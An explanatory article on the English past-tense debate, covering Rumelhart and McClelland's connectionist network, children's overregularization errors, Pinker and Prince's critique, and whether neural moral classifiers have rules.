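# The past-tense debate and the question of whether neural networks learn moral principles

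## The English past tense and three ways to have a rule

The past-tense debate is a dispute in cognitive science over what it takes to have a rule. It began in 1986, when the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a small artificial neural network that learned to produce English past tenses from examples. Nobody had given the network the rule "add -ed", but after training it turned many unfamiliar verbs into the forms the rule would yield. Rumelhart and McClelland thought the network did not have the rule, at least in the sense many linguists then had in mind, and they suspected that children might not have it in that sense either. Seidenberg and Plaut (2014), in *Quasiregularity and Its Discontents*, reviewed 25 years of argument and found it unclear who had won. The same question now comes up about networks that learn to sort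 actions into right and wrong, namely whether a network that gives the answers a rule would give has the rule.

### Regular and irregular verbs

The past tense is a minor part of English grammar. According to Seidenberg and Plaut, it became a major subject of dispute because most verbs follow a single pattern, speakers readily extend that pattern to new verbs, and the rest depart from it to differing degrees.

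Regular verbs add -ed, as in "walk", "walked". The ending has three pronunciations, depending on the last sound of the verb. Verbs ending in a t or d sound take an extra syllable, as in "melted". Verbs ending in any other voiceless consonant (one made without vibration of the vocal cords, such as p or k) take a t sound, as in "walked". All other regular verbs take a d sound, as in "jogged".

About 180 English verbs are irregular, but there are far fewer than 180 ways of being irregular, as Pinker and Prince pointed out in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), the best-known critique of the network. A few verbs, such as "go" with its past "went", stand alone. Many others fall into families by sound. "Sing", "ring" and "drink" become "sang", "rang" and "drank", while "hit" and "cut" do not change. A verb can also sound like the members of a family without belonging to it, so "swim" becomes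 "swam" but "trim" becomes "trimmed". Irregular verbs are disproportionately common. By Marcus's count in *Why do children say "breaked"?* (1996), 86% of the thousand most frequent verbs are regular, yet the handful that a small child uses first are mostly irregular. So the learner meets a general pattern along with exceptions that are themselves partly patterned.

### Invented verbs and children's errors

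*The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (Berko, 1958) described a simple way to test whether a child has learned the past-tense pattern or only a long list of words. Children between four and seven looked at coloured pictures while an experimenter read out a text with a gap at the end. For a picture of a man swinging an object, the experimenter said that the man knows how to rick, that he is ricking, and that he did the same thing yesterday. The child then had to complete a sentence about what he did yesterday. "Rick" is a nonce verb, invented for the test, so the child could not have memorized its past tense. Even so, 73% of the children said "ricked".

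Berko reasoned that a child who says "witches" may simply remember the word, but a child who gives "gutches" as the plural of the invented word "gutch" knows, "albeit unconsciously", a rule that a linguist would put in a grammar.

The results were uneven. Only 36% of the children gave "gutches" as the plural of "gutch". For the past tense, 78% produced an acceptable form of "bing", nearly always "binged", but just 33% said "motted" for "mot", although 73% could say "melted". Those who missed "motted" mostly repeated "mot". Berko concluded that the children had a simpler rule than adults have: add a d sound, which English pronunciation turns into t where necessary, and leave verbs that already end in t or d unchanged. This is a fair reading, since the children's errors were as regular as their correct answers.

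Berko also tested twelve adults, all college graduates. Half of them gave "bang" or "bung" as the past tense of "bing", while only one of 86 children said "bang". These adults applied an irregular pattern to a verb they had never heard, probably because "bing" sounds like "ring" and "sing". The dispute is almost entirely about whether speakers form "ricked" in the same way, by its resemblance to verbs they know, or in a quite different way.

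The other half of the case came from errors in children's everyday speech. Rumelhart and McClelland summarized the observations as three stages. At first the child correctly uses a few very common past tenses, such as "came", "got", "took" and "looked". Later the child knows many more verbs, most of them regular, and can inflect an invented verb such as "rick", but now says "comed" or even "camed" instead of "came". Finally, the child says "came" again and still uses the regular pattern for new verbs. Adding the regular ending to an irregular verb is called overregularization.

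This sequence is tidier than the children. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves warned that the change is gradual, and that one child may use "came", "comed" and "camed" in the same conversation. Firm numbers arrived in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), for which Marcus and five colleagues went through 11,521 irregular past forms in the recorded speech of 83 children. The median rate of overregularization was 2.5%. An extended run of correct use did come before the first error, so the dip is real, but in these records the errors never became the majority. (Other researchers have replied that such averages hide long stretches in which particular children made the error often.)

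Many people took "ricked" and "comed" as proof of an unconscious rule. Parents almost never say "comed", so the child is not imitating them. A child who only stored words one by one would also have no reason to get worse at a word already learned. On this view, the child must have learned something general and applied it to a verb where it does not belong.

That much is hard to deny, but "something general" is a weaker claim than "a rule". Getting from one to the other relied on the assumption that only rules can generalize, which Seidenberg and Plaut describe as almost universal before 1986. Marcus, who defends rules, grants that the errors alone do not establish one, because Rumelhart and McClelland's network makes them too. Networks can also show the dip on very artificial tasks. *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) used numerical problems with a known regularity and known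 exceptions. The networks could get exceptions right early and then get them wrong as they learned the regularity, and this effect was much stronger when exceptions were rare.

### Conforming, implementing, storing

The past-tense debate is difficult partly because "the child has a rule" can mean at least three things. *Does the Eye Know Calculus?* (de Sousa, 1991) illustrates the extremes with a falling stone and a cook.

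The stone's speed matches a formula from physics at every instant, but the stone does not use the formula. Its behaviour is merely rule-conforming, meaning that the rule describes it correctly, whatever produces it.

An explicit rule exists inside a system as a structure of symbols, which the system reads and acts on. A cook who has memorized a recipe and works through it has a rule of this kind, and changing a line of the recipe changes the dish.

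An old mechanical adding machine falls between the two. When the wheel for units passes nine, a peg pushes the wheel for tens forward by one. That is the schoolroom rule for carrying, and the machine does more than happen to agree with it, since it has parts that stand for the digits and a part that does the carrying. Yet it contains no statement of the rule. Such a machine implements the rule, and the rule is implicit in how it works. De Sousa quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins for the general point: a system can execute a program that it does not represent. (How much a system needs, beyond conforming, before it counts as implementing a rule is a harder matter, and philosophers have offered several definitions.)

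The cook's way of having a rule depends on the adding machine's. De Sousa recalls Lewis Carroll's fable in which the Tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but refuses to conclude "q" until someone writes down, as a further premise, the rule that permits the step. The Tortoise can then make the same demand about the new premise, and so on forever. Even the firmest believer in stored rules must therefore accept that a system that reads rules also follows some that are built into how it works. The argument about "-ed" is over whether its rule is stored or built in.

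An engineer can look up and edit a rule that is stored in a machine, but not one that merely describes how the machine behaves. De Sousa borrows Douglas Hofstadter's example of a shared computer that starts to slow to a halt at around 35 users. The number describes the computer's behavior but isn't stored in it, so it would be silly to ask the programmer to find the 35 in memory and raise it to 60.

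Rumelhart and McClelland opposed what they called the "explicit inaccessible rule" view. It holds that the mind stores the rules of its language as propositions, and that the mechanisms for speaking, understanding and judging sentences use them. Speakers cannot recite these rules the way they can recite "i before e except after c", because the propositions sit in a sealed-off subsystem or in a code that only the language system can use. On this view, learners form hypotheses about the rules and drop those that do not fit what they hear.

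They proposed instead that rules may describe a mechanism's performance even though the mechanism contains no statement of them. Their example, which they took from Elizabeth Bates, was the honeycomb. Balls of wax press against one another and form a regular pattern of cells, which a rule describes although nothing in the wax states it.

The biology of the example has not entirely held up. In *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space by worker construction activity*, Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2026) stress that worker bees add and shape every wall, so comb does not build itself. But they found no sign of a built-in instruction to make angles of 120 degrees. Where a wax barrier left only 180 degrees of room at a junction, the bees split it into two angles of roughly 90. As the bees wore the barrier away and a third cell joined, the angles moved towards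 120. The researchers suggest that each worker tries to make a roughly round cell, and that hexagons result when neighbouring workers do the same. The comparison therefore survives but is less neat, because the bees may well follow a rule that differs from the one describing the finished comb.

Both sides of the past-tense debate accepted that speakers mostly conform to the rules of English but mostly cannot state them. Rumelhart and McClelland also held that a rule is a close summary of what people do, and that the places where it fails are clues to the real mechanism. In earlier work they had modelled how people identify letters in briefly shown strings, where a letter is easier to see in a word-like string than in a jumble. This advantage was as large for SLNT, which breaks the rules of English spelling, as for SLET, which obeys them, both in their model and in human readers.

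Pinker and Prince pointed out that a circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems does not show any rules of logic. Finding only connections inside a network is therefore weak evidence that it has no rule, and it could still have one in the way an adding machine does.

### From verbs to verdicts

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that fixes how strongly one unit raises or lowers the activity of the next. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by its connection's weight, adds up the results, and becomes active to a degree that depends on the total. In training, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* entry explains, the trainer presents an example, compares the network's output with the desired one, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After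 many rounds, the network may also do well on examples it wasn't trained on, even though no one has written a rule into it.

A moral classifier is a network that learns in this way from judged cases. It takes a description of an action or situation and outputs a label such as "right", "wrong" or something between. If it labels new cases much as people do, we might say it has a moral principle, a general statement that links a kind of feature to a verdict, such as "lying is wrong". This claim has the same three readings. The network's verdicts might agree with the principle on the cases tried so far, its workings might carry out the principle, or it might contain something like a statement of the principle and use it to reach verdicts.

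A good score does not show which of these readings is correct, or even which principle the verdicts conform to. If every lie in the training cases also hurts somebody, a classifier that responds to lying and one that responds to hurt will score the same on those cases and on any others of the same sort. Their verdicts will differ when a lie spares someone pain or a truth is told in order to wound.

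Real networks can score alike on one test and very differently on another. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of one language network to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and in the order of the training examples. On the usual test, all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested pairs in which the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A copy at the bottom of that range treated any sentence made of the same words as if it followed, and even the best copy got about a third of the pairs wrong.

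This happens on other tasks too. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that in many practical domains, including medical risk prediction, important features of a model's behaviour depended on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets the starting weights. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), small networks all reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of input but differed on unfamiliar ones, where some followed a rule about how often symbols occur and others followed a rule about how they nest.

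None of these networks judged actions, and moral judgments are harder to mark right or wrong. Adults agree that the past tense of "rick" is "ricked", so Berko could mark the children's answers against theirs. There is no such agreement about whether it is wrong to tell a lie that spares someone pain. Some philosophers, called particularists, deny that good moral judgment depends on a stock of principles at all. If they are right, a classifier could judge moral cases well without having learned any principles.

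## How Rumelhart and McClelland's network learned the past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland's network turns the sound of a verb's stem, such as "come", into the sound of a past tense. A fixed encoder converts the stem into a pattern over 460 input units. A pattern associator then turns this into a pattern over 460 output units, which a fixed decoder converts back into sounds. The associator has a weighted connection from every input unit to every output unit, with no layer between. All 211,600 weights start at zero, and training changes only these weights.

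The network's task is much narrower than a child's. On each training trial it receives a stem and its correct past tense, rather than a sentence, so it does not have to identify "came" as a form of "come".

### From "came" to 460 units

The encoder has to give different verbs different patterns. Similar-sounding verbs also need similar patterns, because what the network learns about one verb can help with another only through the input units they share.

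Rumelhart and McClelland started from a scheme Wickelgren proposed in 1969, which breaks a word into overlapping triples of sounds. Each triple consists of a sound and the sounds immediately before and after it, with # marking the edge of the word. "Came" has three sounds (k, a long a, and m), so it yields the triples #-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-#. Rumelhart and McClelland called these triples Wickelphones. The code does not record the order of the triples, but the overlaps nearly always determine it. For example, "slit" and "silt" contain the same four sounds but share no triples.

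There are too many triples to give each its own unit. With 35 distinct sounds there are 42,875 triples, even before counting word edges, and an input unit and an output unit for each would require about two billion connections. With separate units, nothing the network learned about k-a-m would help it with t-a-m.

They therefore broke the sounds themselves into features, on four dimensions:

- whether the sound is an interrupted consonant (such as k or m), a continuous consonant (such as s or w) or a vowel
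- a subdivision of those classes, for example into stops and nasals, or high and low vowels
- whether the speaker makes the sound at the front, middle or back of the mouth
- whether a consonant is voiced or voiceless, or a vowel long or short

Each of the 460 units stands for a combination of three features, one from the middle sound of a triple and one from each neighbour. Rumelhart and McClelland called this combination a Wickelfeature. In k-a-m, the k is an interrupted consonant, and is a stop, back and voiceless. The m is also an interrupted consonant, but is nasal, front and voiced. With the feature "vowel" in the middle, the triple turns on four units: "interrupted, vowel, interrupted", "stop, vowel, nasal", "back, vowel, front" and "voiceless, vowel, voiced". The a is also low, front and long, and each of these features combines with the neighbours' features in the same four ways.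 So k-a-m turns on 16 units, and the three triples in "came" together turn on at most 48.

(The number 460 comes from pruning. Ten features for the middle sound, and eleven for each neighbour once the word edge counts as a feature, would give 1,210 combinations. Rumelhart and McClelland kept the 260 in which both neighbours have features from the same dimension, and 200 for the edges of words.)

In this code, similar-sounding words share many units. The sounds t and k differ on only one of the four dimensions, where in the mouth they are made, so t-a-m shares 12 of its 16 units with k-a-m. Most of what the network learns about one word therefore carries over to the other.

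Rumelhart and McClelland then blurred the code. Whenever the encoder turned on a unit, it also had a 90% chance of turning on each unit that shared the same middle feature and exactly one of the two neighbouring features. They fixed this random choice once for each triple, so that a given word always produced the same pattern. Blurring enlarges every verb's pattern and speeds up generalization, but it makes verbs harder to tell apart. At 90%, they had no trouble decoding any of the verbs they studied.

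Rumelhart and McClelland chose the encoding's features themselves rather than having the network learn them. They acknowledged choosing features that would make the regularities of the past tense easy to pick up, but critics later charged that the encoding had supplied the rule. The encoding was also rough and gave identical codes to six pairs of sounds.

### Firing and learning

Given a stem, each output unit first adds up its weighted signals. For output unit i, this total, the net input, is

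netᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

where aⱼ is the activity of input unit j, either 1 or 0, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from j to i. Because inactive units contribute nothing, the net input is simply the sum of the weights from the units that are on.

The output unit then comes on or stays off at random, with a probability that depends on how far the net input exceeds the unit's threshold, θᵢ:

p(aᵢ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(netᵢ − θᵢ)/T))

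This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. When the net input equals the threshold, the unit comes on half the time. It nearly always comes on when the input is well above the threshold, and almost never when the input is well below it. T, which Rumelhart and McClelland called the temperature, sets how gradually the probability rises with the input. At a high temperature the units respond erratically, and at a low one they come on almost only when the input exceeds the threshold.

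The randomness affects the comparison with children in two ways. It lets the same network give different answers to the same verb on different occasions, much as one child may say both "came" and "comed". It also slows learning, so the regular verbs interfere with the irregular ones for longer. This slower learning, which results from a choice by the modellers, makes the dip in performance easier to see.

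The network learns by the perceptron rule, which Frank Rosenblatt had published more than twenty years earlier. Each output unit has a target, the value it would have in the correct past tense. If the unit matches its target, nothing changes. If it is off and should be on, the weights from all the active input units go up by 1 and its threshold goes down by 1. If it is on and should be off, the changes are reversed. For units without randomness, this procedure has been proven to find weights that get every answer right, provided that such weights exist. For random units, it can make the chance of error as small as one likes, under the same condition.

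The procedure corrects one unit at a time, using only that unit's error and the inputs that were active. It does not take into account whether a verb is regular.

### The rule of 78, worked by hand

Rumelhart and McClelland's full network had 211,600 weights, too many to follow individually, so they first demonstrated the learning in a smaller network with eight input units and eight output units. They fixed the thresholds at 0 and the temperature at 15.

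Suppose three input units are active and each has a weight of +15 to some output unit. The net input is 45. Dividing by the temperature, 15, gives 3, and 1/(1 + e⁻³) is about 0.95, so the unit turns on about 95% of the time. With three weights of −15, it turns on about 5% of the time. Each output unit is therefore right about 95% of the time, but all eight are right at once only about two times in three.

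A network of this size can store at most eight unrelated pairs of patterns accurately, but it can store more if the pairs follow a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland used an example they called the rule of 78. Every input pattern has one active unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The output keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 247 becomes 248, and 168 becomes 167. The rule produces 18 pairs. It resembles the English past tense in that most of the word stays the same while the end changes in a predictable way.

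After training on all 18 pairs, the network had learned them. Output unit 7 had a weight of about +51 from input 8, about −50 from input 7, and close to zero from every other input. Those weights produce the swap whichever other units are active.

Rumelhart and McClelland also tested a rule with an exception, in which 147 stays 147. To imitate a small child's vocabulary, they first trained a fresh network on only two pairs, this exception and the regular pair 258 to 257, showing it each pair 20 times. According to their tables, inputs 1, 4 and 7 each had a weight of +12 to output unit 7. Given 147, that unit had a net input of 36, so it correctly came on about 92% of the time.

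The network had not learned any rule at this point. Both of its training pairs ended in 7, and all the weights it had acquired into output unit 7 were positive. Given 247, which should become 248, it would have added weights of 11, 12 and 12 and very probably turned on unit 7 as well.

Rumelhart and McClelland then trained the network on all 18 patterns, 17 regular ones and the exception. The table tracks its response to 147, which should turn unit 7 on and leave unit 8 off.

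| Training so far | Net input to unit 7 | Net input to unit 8 | Unit 7 comes on | Unit 8 comes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pairs, 20 times each | +36 | −33 | 92% | 10% |
| 10 cycles of all 18 pairs | −13 | +14 | 30% | 72% |
| 40 cycles | −8 | +17 | 37% | 76% |
| 500 cycles | +49 | −49 | 96% | 4% |

After ten cycles, the small network usually answered 147 with the regular 148, an error equivalent to "comed". The weights from inputs 1 and 4 to output 7 were already 11 each, but 17 regular pairs had lowered the weight from input 7 to −35, so the total input to output 7 was −13.

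The recovery took far longer than the loss because mistakes on the regular pairs dominated the corrections, and the exception had little effect until those mistakes became rare. By the end, output 7 had weights of +71 from input 1, +70 from input 4 and −92 from input 7. For 147, these add up to +49, so unit 7 turns on. Neither input 1 nor input 4 is enough to outweigh the −92 alone. In the regular pattern 157, for example, input 5 contributes −28, so the total is −49 and unit 7 stays off as it should. The network thus treats 147 differently from its neighbours, though it has no list of exceptions and uses the same weights for all 18 patterns.

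The network got 147 right at the start, then got it wrong, and later got it right again with a quite different set of weights. The first set had worked only because there was almost nothing else to store. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that an association has no fixed form in such a network. The weights needed to store "came" depend on which other verbs the network is storing.

### Ten verbs, then 420

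The full simulation used 506 verbs from a standard count of word frequencies in English. Ten were very frequent: "come", "get", "give", "look", "take", "go", "have", "live", "feel" and "make". Eight of these are irregular. Another 410 were of medium frequency, 334 of them regular and 76 irregular. Rumelhart and McClelland kept the remaining 86, which were rarer, out of training so that they could test the network on new verbs.

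Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network for ten cycles on the ten frequent verbs. They then added the other 410 verbs and trained it for 190 more cycles on all 420. Adding these verbs immediately raised the share of regular verbs in the training set from 20% to 80%.

Rumelhart and McClelland admitted that this training schedule exaggerates how suddenly a child's experience changes. They argued that children hear all kinds of verbs from the beginning but can learn a past tense only for verbs whose present tense they already know fairly well, and that early vocabulary grows explosively at some point. This is a reasonable defence of some change in the mix of verbs, but not of a change within a single cycle. The schedule became one of the critics' main targets.

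During the first ten cycles, the network did equally well on regular and irregular verbs. In the eleventh, its performance began to fall on the frequent irregular verbs but not on the frequent regular ones. The network was already generalizing. On its first exposure to the 410 new verbs, it got between 65% and 75% of the output features right, where chance would give 50%, and it did about ten percentage points better on the regular ones. By the end it produced nearly all the features of all 420 verbs correctly, but it still did slightly worse on the frequent irregular verbs than on the regular ones.

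To find out whether a fall in correct features meant that the network was producing forms like "comed", Rumelhart and McClelland compared candidate answers, which for "give" were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". Each candidate's score, called its response strength, depended on how much of the output pattern it accounted for. When two candidates could both account for a feature, the credit was split between them in proportion to the number of features that each alone accounted for.

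For the frequent irregular verbs, the correct form rose above 0.5 on this measure in the first ten cycles, while the two regularized forms together fell from about 0.2 to 0.1. After the new verbs were added, the regularized forms together were stronger than the correct one from about the 11th to the 30th cycle. The correct form then slowly became the stronger again and remained so.

The network went through the three stages that had seemed to require a rule, but its dip on irregular verbs was much deeper than a typical child's. It favoured regularized forms for about twenty training cycles, whereas Marcus and colleagues later found that such forms were rare in records of children's speech. The comparison is loose because response strengths are only a rough guide to how often a speaker would use each form. Rumelhart and McClelland expected the dip to begin less abruptly if new verbs were introduced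 more gradually.

### Which verbs go wrong

Any system that learns a strong pattern might overapply it, so the particular verbs a learner gets wrong are more telling evidence. For this, Rumelhart and McClelland could draw on Bybee and Slobin's 1982 work with preschool children.

When Bybee and Slobin gave children verb stems and asked for past tenses, the children usually added the regular ending to verbs that did not end in t or d (203 regular endings against 34 unchanged stems), but mostly left verbs that did end in t or d unchanged (157 unchanged stems against 42 regular endings). Verbs ending in t or d already sound like past tenses, and some of them, such as "hit", do stay the same. The network eventually developed the same pattern. In cycles 11 to 15, the regular ending still led for verbs in t or d, by 0.35 to 0.27. By cycles 21 to 30, the unchanged stem led for these verbs by 0.41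 to 0.32, while the regular ending led for other verbs by 0.52 to 0.11.

Children also regularize some kinds of irregular verb more than others. In recordings, preschoolers regularized verbs like "blow" most often and verbs like "feel" and "catch" least, at 13% and 10%. The network also regularized the "blow" group most, and it did comparatively well with "feel" and "catch". It matched the children less well in the middle of the ranking, where it regularized verbs like "break" too much and, in the later cycles, verbs like "sing" too little. Rumelhart and McClelland suspected this was because they had presented all 410 medium-frequency verbs equally often, although the "break" group is more than twice as common as the "sing" group in real English.

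The match at the two ends of the ranking casts some doubt on Bybee and Slobin's explanation. They had proposed that "blew" is hard because it sounds so unlike "blow" that a child may not realize the two go together, and that "felt" is easy because a child can recognize it as a past tense by its final t. Neither could have affected the network, which always received the stem and the past tense as a pair. For the network, "felt" is easy because most verbs add t or d, and "blew" is hard because it breaks that pattern in a way few other verbs do. Children may still have the difficulties that Bybee and Slobin described, but the ranking alone is no longer evidence for them, since the network showed much the same ranking without having those difficulties.

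Children regularize irregular verbs in two ways, adding the ending either to the base form ("goed") or to the past form ("wented"). Stan Kuczaj had found that they shift from the first kind of error towards the second as they get older. In the network, the first kind was clearly stronger early on, and the two were about equally strong by roughly the hundredth cycle. Rumelhart and McClelland also predicted, though nobody had checked, that errors of the second kind should be more common for verbs like "sing", whose last sound is the same in the past tense, than for verbs like "sleep", where the irregular change and the regular ending compete for the end of the word.

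### Verbs it had never met

The 86 held-out verbs are the network's equivalent of Berko's "rick". With no further training, the network got 91% of their features right (92% for regular verbs and 84% for irregular ones).

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because a pattern with 91% of its features right may correspond to the correct word, a different word, or no clear word at all. Rumelhart and McClelland also ran a harder test, in which the decoder had to build an answer from triples of sounds without a list of candidates. The test took about 28 hours of computer time for these 86 verbs, and they estimated that using the method throughout training would have taken more than three years. They counted any form with a strength of at least 0.2 as a response.

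For the 72 regular verbs, the results were as follows:

- For 48 verbs, the correct form was the only one to reach 0.2.
- For 18 verbs, another form reached 0.2, and for 12 of these the correct form did too.
- For 6 verbs ("jump", "pump", "soak", "warm", "trail" and "glare"), nothing reached 0.2.

The correct form appeared for 60 of the 72 verbs. For some of these, a wrong form was a stronger response than the correct one, such as "guard" over "guarded" and "dripted" over "dripped". If only the strongest response counts, the network was right for 55 verbs, or about three-quarters.

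The network made several kinds of errors. Some followed irregular patterns, such as "slept" as the past tense of "slip". Seven marked the past tense twice, as in "typted" and "stepted". All seven involved verbs that take a t sound in the past tense, and Rumelhart and McClelland suggested looking for this pattern in children's speech. A few errors were strange, such as "membled" for "mail" (behind the correct "mailed") and "toureder" for "tour" (ahead of "toured"). Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that people would be unlikely to produce these. They thought that extra connections among the output units might filter them out, but had not had time to try. Critics saw a deeper fault in the network's excessive dependence on the sound of the verb, which Seidenberg and Plaut illustrate with "toureder".

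On verbs it had not been trained on, the network chose correctly among the three pronunciations of -ed and never gave a wrong one a strength above 0.2. This is the best evidence in the chapter that it had learned a general pattern, including when each pronunciation applies.

The network mostly regularized the 14 new irregular verbs, as in "catched", "digged" and "teared", but it also extended irregular patterns to some of them, correctly producing "bid", "wept" and "clung". "Wept" and "weeped" were almost equally strong, at 0.33 and 0.34. The network had not been trained on "weep", so it must have based "wept" on verbs such as "keep" and "sleep". Half of the adults in Berko's study similarly gave "bing" an irregular past tense.

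Rumelhart and McClelland conceded that their network did not apply rules perfectly, but replied that children don't either. The children in Berko's study gave regular past tenses for only 51% of her invented verbs. The comparison is fair for the totals, but it leaves out the kinds of error. The children who missed "motted" mostly repeated "mot", and nothing in Berko's results resembles the network's "membled". The network's figures also come from a single training run.

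### Lawful behaviour without a stored rule

Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 network used one procedure to produce the past tense of every verb, whether regular or irregular, familiar or new, though it did so imperfectly. Before then, as Seidenberg and Plaut put it, handling both irregular and new verbs seemed to require a rule and a memory side by side, because a rule can produce "baked" and "daked" (from an invented verb) but not "took", while memory can supply "baked" and "took" but not "daked".

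Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child might learn the past tense the same way. The child would not have to work out what the rule is, or even that there is one, or decide whether a verb is regular. The child would say "comed" because what they had learned from the many similar verbs that take the regular ending outweighed the little they had learned about "come" itself. The error would not show that the child had formed a hypothesis about English and applied it too widely.

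The network stores its associations between stems and past tenses in the same connections, where similar ones blend and strengthen one another. If no two stems had any features in common, it could still learn pairs, up to a limit, but it would never regularize anything. Rumelhart and McClelland thought it was not quite right to call the network a single large rule for turning stems into past tenses, or to say that it stores pairs of words by rote and generalizes from them when given a new verb.

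Rumelhart and McClelland held that one can explain how children learn the past tense without treating a rule "as anything more than a description of the language". They did not say that linguists should give up rules, and they expected rules to be even better at describing how people speak than how they perceive letters.

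## Pinker and Prince's objections and the networks built in reply

In their 1988 critique, Pinker and Prince called the past-tense network a tour de force because it makes exact predictions that other people can check. They checked those predictions and concluded that the network fails as a theory of how children learn. Some of their objections concern the network's awkward way of encoding words, which later modellers soon replaced. Others apply to any network that turns the sound of a verb directly into the sound of its past tense, and these have proved much harder to answer.

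### What the sound code gets wrong

Rumelhart and McClelland's encoder records which triples of sounds a word contains, but not their order or how often each one occurs. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". "Albal" yields the triples #-a-l, a-l-b, l-b-a, b-a-l and a-l-#. "Albalbal" yields the same five because its extra sounds only repeat some of them, so no amount of training could teach a network with this code to treat the two words differently.

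Few English words cause this problem, so it does little practical damage. A more serious flaw for English is that the code poorly reflects which words sound alike. In the history of the language, "brid" became "bird" and "thrid" became "third", and such swaps are fairly common because the two forms sound similar. Yet "brid" and "bird" share no triples. Splitting the triples into features helps only a little, since "brid" is still as far from "bird" by that measure as it is from "bald".

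The code also makes some very odd rules easy to learn. A network can learn to reverse every word, so that "pit" becomes "tip", as easily as it can learn to repeat every word unchanged. It has to connect each feature triple to its mirror image instead of to itself. No human language forms words by reversing them, so Pinker and Prince objected that the network can learn too much. If a learner can pick up any correlation, its success with English does not explain why the world's languages use so few of the possible patterns, and a more powerful network would be even more open to this objection.

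Pinker and Prince also objected to treating the past tense in isolation. The three pronunciations of -ed also occur in "a kicked dog", "long-nosed" and "one-handed", none of which is a past tense. The plural endings in "hawks", "dogs" and "hoses" vary in much the same way. Pinker and Prince explained these patterns with one basic ending for each purpose and a few general facts about English pronunciation, such as its ban on a double t or d at the end of a word. A network trained only on past tenses would have to learn the pattern again for every other ending. This is a real limitation, but it applies to any model trained on a single ending, including one that learns rules.

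### Verbs that sound alike

The network receives only a verb's sound, so it must give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, although English speakers say "rang" and "wrung". It also can't distinguish the two verbs pronounced "lie", whose past tenses are "lied" (told an untruth) and "lay" (reclined).

Adding features of meaning to the input would separate such pairs. Pinker and Prince expected this to cause new trouble, because meaning is a poor guide to the past tense. "Hit", "strike" and "slap" mean similar things but become "hit", "struck" and "slapped", while "stand" and "understand" mean different things but change in the same way. This argument is weaker than their original objection, because a network might learn to give meaning very little weight except where two verbs sound the same, and nobody had tried it on this model.

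Their better evidence comes from verbs made from nouns. A baseball player who hits a fly ball that somebody catches has "flied out", not "flown out". Soldiers "ringed" the city, and a hockey player "high-sticked" the goalie. In each case, speakers don't use the irregular past tense of the verb that sounds the same. Pinker and Prince argue that an irregular past tense belongs to a particular verb root in memory. A noun such as "fly ball" has no past tense, so a verb made from it gets the regular ending.

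Nobody teaches this at school. Pinker and Prince cite the writer H. L. Mencken, who noticed people in the 1920s starting to say "broadcasted" and "joy-rided" even though purists urged them to say "broadcast" and "joy-rode". "Broadcast" has since become the standard form, which weakens that half of the example. If the explanation is right, choosing a past tense requires knowing which word one is using and where it came from, and the word's sound doesn't contain either fact.

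### An ending for any stem

In the rule "stem + ed", the word "stem" is a variable that stands for any verb, whatever it sounds like, so a speaker who has the rule can use it on a verb unlike any they have heard. Rumelhart and McClelland's network has no such variable. When it learns "patted", it strengthens connections to the ending from all the active features of "pat", including those of the initial p, although only the final t matters. Over many verbs, the last sound comes to have the most influence on the ending, but the rest of the word keeps some. The network may therefore produce the ending only weakly, or not at all, for a new verb that shares too few features with the trained ones.

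The network's lack of a variable also means that nothing in its design makes regular verbs keep their stems. The rule preserves the stem because it only adds to it, whereas the network must learn to copy the stem feature by feature. Pinker and Prince drew a sharper example from languages that form words by repeating a whole stem, roughly as in "boom-boom". The network could memorize the doubled forms of familiar sound patterns, but it could not learn "say the stem twice" because nothing in it stands for the stem.

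They looked for direct evidence in the six new verbs, such as "jump" and "pump", for which the network gave no answer. People hesitate over a new verb when it resembles a family of irregular verbs, but none of these six particularly does. Several do resemble one another, or other verbs that the network got wrong ("trail" is close to "mail", and "soak" to "smoke"). We would expect this pattern if the network had learned the ending for some groups of similar-sounding verbs and not for others, although six verbs from one training run can't prove that it had.

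### Four ways to count the errors

Rumelhart and McClelland published the network's responses to all 72 regular verbs they had kept out of training, so Pinker and Prince could score them again. Pinker and Prince counted 24 verbs for which the network gave either no response or a wrong form with a strength of at least 0.2. They set aside four whose errors a person might conceivably make. Of the remaining 20, or 28% of the 72, six had no response and 14 had odd forms, including "membled" for "mailed", "squakt" for "squatted" and seven doubled endings.

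The same answers support quite different totals:

| What counts as a failure | Verbs | Share of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct form does not reach 0.2 | 12 | 17% |
| The correct form is not the strongest response | 17 | 24% |
| No answer, or a form people would be unlikely to produce | 20 | 28% |
| No answer, or any wrong form that reaches 0.2 | 24 | 33% |

The top row is the most favourable reading of Rumelhart and McClelland's results, and the last two rows are Pinker and Prince's readings. Their 28% mistakenly counts "smoke" twice, because the list of odd forms includes it once unchanged and once with a doubled ending. Counting it once gives 19 verbs, or 26%. The count also includes "mail", although "mailed" was stronger than "membled". The second row is probably the fairest, since a speaker says one thing at a time.

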